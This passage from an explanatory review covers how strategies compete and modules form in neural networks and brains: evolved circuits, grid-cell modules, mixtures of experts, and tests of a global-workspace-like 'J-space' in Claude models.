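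Gibson and colleagues found one sign of a more lasting mixture of strategies. They estimated that with more than about 256 chains, a fully trained network would memorise only some of them, and that this share would fall as the number of chains rose. The network would presumably keep using inference for the rest. This estimate is another extrapolation, and it describes the two strategies handling different chains more than competing over each one.

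Stopping training early can also leave a network with a mixture of strategies that further training would have removed. Developers stop training language models long before the models have learned everything in the data, so a released model may well contain such a mixture, and the balance between its strategies would depend on when training stopped.

### Evidence from language models

All these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks in which the researchers could list the sensible strategies in advance. Ordinary text allows far more strategies, and nobody has a complete list. Li and Li's measurements of a language model during training gave only a weak hint of competition.

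*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared a small artificial task with a real language model. In the artificial task, a transformer saw pieces of several number sequences, each with its own rule and label. When a label reappeared, the transformer had to resume that sequence. It learned to continue a resumed sequence long before it learned to use the label to predict the first item after it. Swapping in the wrong label ruined the first prediction but hardly affected the later ones, and completely distinct circuits predicted the first and second items.

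The second mechanism did not use the label even when the label was necessary. The researchers arranged the sequences so that the first item after the label fitted all of them and only the label identified which one was continuing. The transformer still got the first item right but failed on the second. This looks like informational encapsulation, since the label was relevant and another mechanism in the same network had just used it. Competition for gradient could explain this failure. During training, the previous item almost always identified the sequence, so also using the label would have reduced the error very little. Daniels and colleagues did not test this explanation.

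They found a similar gap in OLMo, an open language model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. When the model had to work out a translation task from examples, it learned to continue a correct answer earlier in training than it learned to start one reliably. This suggests that real language models also use separate mechanisms within one task. But these mechanisms work on different parts of the answer, so both can last without one having to replace the other.

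Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, cite work by Yin and Steinhardt on heads that represent the task shown by a prompt's examples. Some of these heads began as heads that find a match and copy what followed it, then changed role with further training. This resembles the reuse in Singh and colleagues' network, but a head can change roles without the old and new roles having competed.

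Niu and colleagues followed Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, through training. The 12-billion-parameter model learned to repeat random sequences of common word pieces before it could repeat sequences of rare ones. The gap narrowed but never closed, which suggests that even a simple copying strategy depends on the statistics of the training text. To find out whether another strategy is holding copying back, researchers would have to slow the learning of one circuit in a language model and see whether the other takes over, as Gibson and colleagues did in a small model.

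## When learning or evolution produces modules, and whether building them in helps

Competition during training affects which strategies a network ends up with, but not necessarily whether those strategies occupy separate parts of it. Simon's parable of the watchmakers gives a general reason to expect separate parts in anything built step by step. Researchers have since looked for more specific causes by evolving or training networks under different conditions.

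### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, z and w. Their program made random changes to a population of circuits, kept the ones that came closest to the goal, and repeated this over many generations. They switched the goal back and forth between

(x differs from y) AND (z differs from w)

(x differs from y) OR (z differs from w)

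The two goals require different answers for half of the 16 possible inputs, because the first is true for 4 of them and the second for 12. But both need the same two comparisons. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison can switch goals by changing only how it combines the results, whereas one that mixes the comparisons together may need changes in many places.

When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits met it but were mostly not modular. When the goal alternated between ones that shared sub-goals, the circuits became modular and adapted quickly after each switch. Alternating between goals with no sub-goals in common did not have this effect, and modularity declined once the goal stopped changing.

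The result supports the claim that evolution favours parts that can change separately, but only if the environment keeps requiring changes that match those parts. Kashtan and Alon chose goals that changed in this way, and it is hard to say how often natural environments do.

### The price of a connection

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can evolve even if the goal never changes. Their networks received eight pixels and had to detect whether the left four and the right four both contained certain patterns. The researchers selected some populations for accuracy alone, and others for both accuracy and fewer, shorter connections. The networks in the second group were more modular, and many of them divided into a left half and a right half. They also adapted faster to new goals, although the researchers had not selected them for that.

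Connecting each of eight inputs to each of eight middle units takes 64 links, but splitting them into two separate groups, each with four inputs and four middle units, takes only 32. The task doesn't need to combine information from left and right until the last step, so the other 32 links add to the connection penalty unnecessarily. If the task instead required comparing every left pixel with every right one, the penalty might make the network sparser without dividing it.

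Han and colleagues note that the brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and that it could save energy by activating only a few neurons for each task. But language models also develop specialised neurons, even though their training does not penalise the number of active neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation.

This doesn't rule out a penalty on connections, however. Weight decay, which developers usually apply to language models, is a similar penalty. Training otherwise identical models with and without weight decay would show whether it contributes to their specialisation.

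### Interference between tasks

Han and colleagues favour another explanation, which draws on work by Nancy Kanwisher. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, an understanding of people's motives and some physics, all at once. The argument is roughly this:

1. A system that does several kinds of computation on the same input must keep them from corrupting one another.
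2. It must also be able to improve at one kind without becoming worse at another.
3. Separate groups of neurons provide both kinds of protection.
4. So training on varied problems tends to produce separate groups of neurons.

The third step is true, but separate neurons are not the only protection. Suppose a network's answer on each task is a weighted sum of the activity of two neurons. Task A produces the activity (1, 1), and a training step on A adds 0.1 to both weights, which raises A's answer by 0.2. The effect on task B depends on B's activity:

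| Activity on task B | Change in B's answer | Neurons shared with A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.1 | One |
| (1, −1) | 0 | Both |
| (0, 0), with B using a third neuron | 0 | None |

Learning A does not affect B when the products of the two tasks' activities add up to zero. This is true in the last two cases, even though the tasks share both neurons in one of them.

If activity cannot be negative, as in nerve cells, those products add up to zero only when no neuron is active in both tasks. The argument that avoiding interference requires separate neurons is therefore stronger for brains. Neurons in the language models that Han and colleagues tested can have negative activity, so tasks could share neurons without this kind of interference.

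The fourth step has other gaps. Interference is most severe when a network learns one task after another, but language models train on all kinds of text mixed together, so training can find weights that suit several tasks at once. Sharing neurons can also be useful, as when practice reading "dint" improves reading of "tint".

There is evidence that a network trained on several tasks can learn to process them separately. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Katharina Dobs and colleagues, in which a network trained to recognise both faces and objects split into two separate subnetworks. But the experiment does not show that interference between the tasks caused the split. A better test would vary how much two tasks interfere, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the neurons used for each task separate more when interference is greater.

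Biologists take the separate evolution of echolocation in bats and whales as a sign that it is useful. Han and colleagues also argue that specialisation in both brains and language models might be a similar sign. The comparison is suggestive, but brains and language models are not fully independent cases, because the models learn from text that people wrote.

### Modules that competition creates

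The case for keeping computations apart is clearer for grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) explains that each of these neurons is active at a set of places that form a triangular grid across the animal's surroundings. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* describes at least four groups of grid cells, each with its own grid spacing, that work independently. Theorists had predicted separate groups because grids with different spacings cannot coexist in the same attractor network.

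The spacing increases in steps along a strip of brain tissue, although many properties of the tissue might be expected to change gradually. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete proposed an explanation that they call peak selection. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Active neurons inhibit others near them, so activity breaks up into evenly spaced bumps. The spacing depends on how far the inhibition reaches.
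2. One kind of interaction reaches gradually further along the strip. On its own, it would make the spacing increase smoothly.
3. Another kind has the same reach everywhere. It favours a few particular spacings over those in between.
4. At each point, the possible spacings compete, because a bump that fits one spacing suppresses activity that would fit another. The spacing with the most combined support wins.
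5. The same spacing keeps winning along a stretch of the strip until the gradual change has gone far enough to favour the next one. The spacing then jumps.

As a simplified example, suppose the fixed interaction favours patterns with 2, 3 or 4 bumps per metre equally. The gradual interaction favours c bumps per metre, where c falls smoothly from 4 to 2 along the strip, and the support for a pattern with k bumps per metre is −(k − c)². Where c is 2.6, the pattern with 3 bumps has the most support, at −0.16 against −0.36 for the pattern with 2. Where c is 2.4, these figures are reversed, so the pattern with 2 bumps has the most support. A fall in c from 2.6 to 2.4 therefore changes the spacing from 33 to 50 centimetres, but a larger fall from 3.4 to 2.6 doesn't change it.

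In this account, competition creates the modules. The neurons' activity settles into an equilibrium at every point, and a module is a stretch of tissue where the same pattern has won, so its boundaries don't have to be set in advance. A mind could therefore have modules because its processes compete, and evidence for modules would not be evidence against competition, or vice versa.

Some evidence supports the ingredients. Pilly and Grossberg (2014), in *How does the modular organization of entorhinal grid cells develop?*, cite experiments that found mainly inhibitory connections among grid cells. Khona and colleagues also predict that the spacings of neighbouring modules should be in ratios close to those of consecutive whole numbers, such as 3/2 or 4/3.

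But other models produce steps too. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) combines a gradual increase in the reach of inhibition with excitatory connections along the strip. It gives a range of 1.4 to 1.7 for the average ratios found in animals. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017) instead varies how quickly the neurons adapt. Its simulated neurons would have had smoothly varying spacings in isolation, but formed discrete groups once connected. Steps are therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms, and the exact ratios are a better test.

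All the grid modules also do the same kind of job at different scales. Peak selection explains how a smooth gradient can produce sharp boundaries, but it does not explain why one part of a brain would handle language and another arithmetic.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

In a 2025 study, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested whether modular wiring leads to functional specialisation. They built networks from two densely connected groups of neurons, gave each group its own input, and varied the number of connections between the groups. Each group specialised in its own input mainly when the network's resources were tight and the features of its environment were meaningfully separable, so modular wiring did not in general guarantee specialisation. Specialisation could also change while the network processed an input.

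Suppose two groups of 100 neurons each have a link between every pair of neurons in the same group, and 500 links between the groups. The modularity score Q is about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. But if each group receives an image of one handwritten digit, four on–off signals are enough to transmit which digit it was to the other group. With 500 links between them, either group could easily compute something that depends on both digits.

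This limits what we can infer from a wiring diagram, including a brain's. It also makes the result of Clune and colleagues harder to interpret. Their networks' divisions often matched the two halves of the task, but the task had two natural halves and connections were penalised. Much the same conditions favoured specialisation in Béna and Goodman's networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

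Training may also fail to produce a clean division where one is possible. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Because the input is only a position, every neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture, which makes these networks unusually easy to inspect.

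One network, which generates a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, usually without a fixed target. The researchers then used gradient descent to train another network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull.

The networks produced practically identical pictures in different ways. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opened the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry was not clear until the last layer, and changing the weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

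Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it has separate mechanisms for what should be one thing, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that networks can be equivalent when we only observe their outputs but not when we intervene on them.

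The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network's functions might have been cleanly separated across patterns of activity instead of single neurons, as a and b are in a network whose neurons store a + b and a − b.

The comparison is also uneven. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, so Picbreeder's users may have introduced the structure by choosing them. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before any picture looked like a skull. The other network was trained on one finished picture, and nothing in that training rewarded it for handling variations. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a cleaner network, but they have not tried it.

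Gradient descent isn't necessarily the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human guidance, setting existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets to reproduce. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at one target is at least part of the cause. This also fits Kashtan and Alon's experiment, in which circuits were tangled under a fixed goal but developed separate parts when the goal kept changing.

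The evidence from large models is much weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but a model might improve its answers without unifying the mechanisms behind them. In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Each of these tests used only three attempts, and the word task also conflicted with the model's tendency to write grammatical sentences.

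Kumar and colleagues cite the rules of thumb that language models use for arithmetic as further evidence of fracture. But Goodfire found that a Llama model uses one addition module for both sums and months, which is evidence against fracture. Language models may well have some unified skills and some fractured ones.

### Routers and experts

Engineers can also build separate parts into a network. In a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token (a piece of text) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares these experts to specialised regions of the brain.

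In a typical design, the experts replace the block of ordinary neurons in a layer, while all tokens share the same attention heads. The router gives every expert a score and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the router keeps only the top two, it rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The layer then runs only those two experts and adds their outputs in those proportions.

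The experts compete for tokens, and a small early lead can grow because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use. This keeps all the experts in use but doesn't make any of them specialize in a subject area. A router could keep the penalty low by sending commas to one expert and verbs to another.

Mistral AI reported in 2024 that the experts in its open model Mixtral showed no obvious division by subject. The router was more sensitive to the form of the text. For example, it tended to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Han and colleagues point out that developers have adopted mixtures of experts mainly for efficiency, since each token uses only a fraction of the model's parameters.

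Experts may even make fracture worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that separating functions could reduce entanglement, but that several experts might each have to learn the same principle. They regard the overall effect as an open question.

### Four experts with assigned jobs

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to make experts divide their work as brain networks do. They started with small trained language models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads. The copies were to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router chose one expert for each token in each layer. The training had three stages:

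1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers. Another language model had labelled each phrase with the expert that should handle it.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 general examples, without the labels.

The division largely persisted through the third stage, although nothing in that stage required it. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced mathematics scores, and removing the language expert reduced scores on nearly everything. Most tokens went to the language expert in the early layers and to the other experts in later layers, an order the researchers had not imposed.

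Removing the social expert slightly improved performance on mathematics, perhaps because the router had sent that expert some tokens that another would have handled better. Although this resembles competition, the social expert could not oppose the logic expert directly on the same token, because each token goes to only one expert per layer.

The experts are specialised but not encapsulated. Each can attend to all the earlier tokens, whichever expert processed them.

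The results also depended on what the researchers copied. When they used ordinary experts with shared attention heads, a model with 1 billion parameters divided its work as intended, and smaller models did so partly, but models with 1.7 and 3 billion did not, despite the same labelled training. So labelled training does not always make experts divide the work by subject.

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe their model as matching or outperforming comparable ones. Whether that is fair depends on the comparison. These are the scores of the versions based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in per cent:

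| Test | Undivided model | Four experts without assigned jobs | Four experts with assigned jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Harder mathematics | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge in many subjects | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

Assigning jobs mostly helped a model that already had four experts, but the undivided model was still ahead on all four tests in the table. The undivided model was ahead on seven of the full set of eight tests, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. It was also ahead on seven of eight at 1 billion parameters. After further training on people's preferences, however, the 1-billion-parameter model with experts averaged 26.8% on the four tests in the table, compared with 25.4% for the undivided model.

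The model with experts also has to store about four copies of every layer, although it uses only one at a time. Its clearest advantage is that users can control its answers. They can switch off the social expert for a more analytical answer, or keep only the social and language experts for a more sympathetic one. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that any of this works in models larger than 3 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

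### One module, many copies

The opposite design uses many copies of one general-purpose module. Kvalsund and Lepperød connect it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1970s hypothesis. He proposed that the cortex consists of small columns of neurons that have much the same structure but do different jobs because they receive different inputs. Anatomists still dispute how similar the columns are and whether they serve any particular purpose.

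In the strictest version of the design, all the copies share the same weights. Twenty separate modules with 10,000 weights each would have 200,000 weights to learn, but twenty copies of one module have only 10,000. Each weight also gets training from all twenty positions, which pushes the module towards a solution that works in any of them.

Kvalsund and Lepperød review experiments in which building in modules made systems more adaptable. For example, copies of one module can each control a limb of a simulated robot and exchange messages. Some of these systems kept working after the robot lost a limb, and some could control bodies they had not met in training. Copies can also swap roles if their inputs are swapped, which would be harder for modules with fixed jobs.

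Sharing weights also prevents one form of fracture, because two copies can't learn different versions of the same skill. But a single module could still contain several overlapping rules of thumb, and it has to be large enough for every role. Kvalsund and Lepperød call the results promising but say that theory is lacking. Much of their evidence comes from controlling bodies such as robots, whose legs have similar jobs. Grammar and arithmetic may have less in common, so it's harder to predict whether copies of one small module could learn both.

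## Specialised processors that compete for a shared workspace

A system with separate parts has to combine their results, however those parts arose. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, describes a way to do this that involves both modularity and competition. Many specialised processors for vision, language, movement and other functions work in parallel and largely independently. They compete to put their results into a workspace, a shared channel of limited capacity that makes the winning result available to all of them. The system stays nearly decomposable because the processors exchange little outside this channel.

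Baars meant this as a theory of conscious access, which covers whatever a person can report, hold in mind and reason with. Jean-Pierre Changeux, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache turned it into a theory about neurons. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe this workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as a network of neurons with long fibres. These neurons are found throughout the brain but are most common in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The first version, in 1998, came from work on the Stroop task.

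### Ignition

In this theory, information enters the workspace through ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. A stimulus too weak to trigger ignition produces only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits.

Feedback can explain why ignition is sudden and lasting. Suppose a group of neurons switches on when its total input exceeds 1 and, once on, sends 0.8 back to itself. An outside input of 0.9 leaves it off, and one of 1.1 turns it on. The group then stays on even if the outside input falls to 0.3, because 0.3 + 0.8 is still more than 1. For any outside input between 0.2 and 1, the group is stable either on or off, much as either answer can be stable in the two-unit choice model with strong mutual inhibition. Ignition is therefore an equilibrium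 that the brain reaches within a single decision.

Claire Sergent and colleagues looked for such a threshold in 2021. They played people faint sounds and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds onwards, the same sound produced sustained activity on some trials and not on others, rather than an intermediate amount on all of them. This late activity predicted whether people reported hearing the sound. The split also appeared when people listened without a task, but the frontal regions that help carry out tasks then seemed not to be involved. The experiment is good evidence of a sudden transition, but weaker evidence that the transition must involve the whole proposed network.

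### A test that both sides agreed in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment, and on what each theory predicts, before anyone sees the results. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published one comparing the workspace theory with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to densely interconnected tissue, mainly at the back of the brain. The researchers studied 256 people using fMRI, magnetic sensors around the head, or electrodes already implanted to treat epilepsy. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

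The results supported the workspace theory's prediction that frontal and early visual areas would synchronise in a way that depended on what the person was seeing. A second prediction held only in part, because the frontal cortex carried information about an image's category but not, for example, about which way a face was turned. The theory also predicted ignition when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, since both events change what the person sees, but the researchers generally found no second ignition. The back of the brain did not show the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted.

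The missing second ignition is a serious problem if ignition is supposed to mark every change in the workspace. A supporter could reply that people had little reason to notice exactly when an image vanished. The images were also always clearly visible, so the study could not compare stimuli that people saw with ones they missed, the comparison that provides the strongest evidence for ignition. The result for faces is a separate problem because people can say which way a face is turned. If the frontal part of the workspace lacks that detail, they must be getting it from somewhere else.

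### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in models built by Anthropic, where they work. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can put the contents of their workspace into words, and searched for activity that makes a model ready to say a particular word. Circuit tracing explains a single answer, whereas their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, averages over many prompts:

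1. Take the model's running total of activity at one layer and one position in a text. Calculate how a small change in it would alter the final layer's activity, both at that position and at every later one.
2. Average these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result for each layer is a grid of numbers, J.
3. Multiply any new activity, h, by J to estimate what it will contribute to the final layer. Then apply the model's own output weights, W, which turn final activity into a score for each word or piece of a word.

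Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are W × J × h, and the highest-scoring words form a readable list. The averaging matters because a pattern may promote a word only in unusual circumstances. A pattern that raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.5, while one that raises it by 5 in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect in the rest has an average effect of only 0.005.

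This method gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own pattern of activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for all the activity that a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can add up to. They need a limit because the vocabulary is so large that enough patterns together could reproduce almost any activity.

The lists are mostly noise in the first 38% or so of the model's layers. In the last 8% or so, they mainly show the word the model is about to produce. In between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, the list for "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

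About 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 is far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But several words can express one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were in the J-space after the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering each item.

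### One pattern with many uses

If the J-space works like a workspace, many later computations should be able to use the same pattern. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example in which researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about France. Its answers for the capital, language, continent and currency changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan.

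The effect was less reliable across a wider range of questions. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps worked best with countries and worst with number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them with patterns that the method misses.

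In a harder test, the researchers checked whether activity outside the J-space could change the model's answer just as well. They used a separate method to find the model's representation of an unspoken step, such as "spider", and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they prevented the outside part from altering the J-space, its success rate fell to 6%.

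Blocks of neurons in the model's middle layers also amplify these patterns roughly ten times as strongly as random patterns. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in those layers that were best at copying the patterns from one position to another, the model's success at identifying a concept planted in its activity fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Its most likely next word in ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

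### What suppression removes and spares

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active patterns at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell below those of an intact but smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppression hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, or find an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate steps.

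Anthropic describes the spared abilities as automatic and counts recalling simple facts among them. That fits the multiple-choice results, but performance on open-ended trivia also fell below the smaller model's. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks need the J-space.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This looks a little like the Müller-Lyer illusion, because one process was unaffected by information that guided the others. But it is only weak evidence of encapsulation, because the researchers made the swap while the model was reading the question,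 so the process that continued the text could still use the original Spanish passage.

Dehaene and Naccache describe a test closer to Stroop's. A passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "France" in the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different one. The pattern evidently mattered more for overruling the obvious answer than for giving it.

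### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes a response from Dehaene and Naccache, who accept that the J-space resembles their workspace in several ways. Its contents are limited, the model can report them, many processes can use them, and they matter more for deliberate reasoning than for routine processing. Dehaene and Naccache expect a brain to have specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else, but they regard this difference as an implementation detail.

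Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious. They distinguish three claims:

| Claim | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | The model can report some representations and use them flexibly | Strong evidence |
| Privileged stream | These representations also share mechanisms for entry and for affecting other processes | Suggestive but inconclusive |
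| Full workspace | The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them | Modules not shown |

One of their reasons for caution is that the J-lens picks out patterns that influence what the model says later, and such patterns are likely to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works in its own way. This makes the tenfold amplification weaker evidence than it first seems.

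Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not found encapsulated modules, and they do not claim that a language model has the theory's full architecture. The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found could be the theory's processors, but their experiments did not test whether those neurons exchange results through anything like the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. He and his students repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping patterns had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, though Nanda suspects this was because of experimental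 mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the results did not show that Qwen used the intermediate step. The best evidence so far therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### Competition for entry

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that nobody had shown sudden, competitive, all-or-none entry into the J-space. They suggested giving the model stimuli of varying strength. Gurnee and colleagues later added an experiment with ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of the inputs for two country names and gradually changed the proportions. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

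In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. With the most ambiguous blends, some prompts ended up on one side and some on the other, as Sergent's trials did.

This shows a sharp choice between two readings of one word, which is not quite the same as separate processors competing to put their results into a shared channel. The switch also appeared in the model's overall activity, although it was somewhat sharper in the J-space. Such a switch doesn't require feedback, because if each layer multiplies the stronger reading's lead by 1.5, a lead of 0.1 grows to more than 1 in six layers.

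Other results hint at competition. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words soon left the J-space, but this may only reflect the change of topic. The model could hold two concepts at once, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. This is better evidence of a shared limit, though it doesn't show how one concept keeps another out. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what lets a representation into the J-space. A direct test would strengthen one concept's pattern without changing the text and measure whether the other concepts' patterns weaken.

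### Does the activity sustain itself?

Ignition also has to last. The brain sustains activity through loops between regions, which a single forward pass through the model lacks, and Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a key difference. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the model's many layers and its processing of its own earlier output can partly substitute for loops. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points reduce the difference.

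A model may not need to sustain an idea, because attention lets it look up earlier activity. In one experiment, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space partway through the copied sentence. The instruction was still in the text, so Claude could have retrieved the idea afresh at each position rather than holding it in mind.

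Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the J-space helps connect events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so that sequences beginning with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. So the J-space seems to help connect the two words across a gap, either by keeping "violin" active or by helping the model retrieve it. Blocking attention to the first word partway through the sequence would help distinguish these explanations.

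### Does a workspace combine results or only collect them?

A shared channel lets one process use what another produces, which solves part of the problem of combining specialised results. The swaps from France to China suggest that several computations in a language model read a common format. A transformer's design hardly restricts the flow of information, so it needs a shared channel less than a brain with encapsulated modules would.

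Choosing what to combine is harder. Carruthers's account of a modular mind has the same problem, which inner speech does not solve. Someone who has noticed 100 things in a morning could pick three of them in 161,700 ways, and a workspace with room for only a few ideas cannot try them all.

The theory's best answer is that the winner of one competition changes the next. Suppose the flashing oven clock enters the workspace first. A process that deals with electricity responds with "power cut", which strengthens the memory of the thawing freezer. No process has to evaluate all three facts in advance, but each must still detect what is relevant to it. The workspace breaks one large judgement of relevance into many smaller ones, and the theory does not explain how the processes make them.

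A workspace also has to represent how its contents relate to one another. If it held only the words "man", "lion" and "killed", it could not show whether the man or the lion died. The J-lens produces only a list like this, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models organise these concepts in ways it can't detect. If so, a structure that nobody has yet described does much of the combining.
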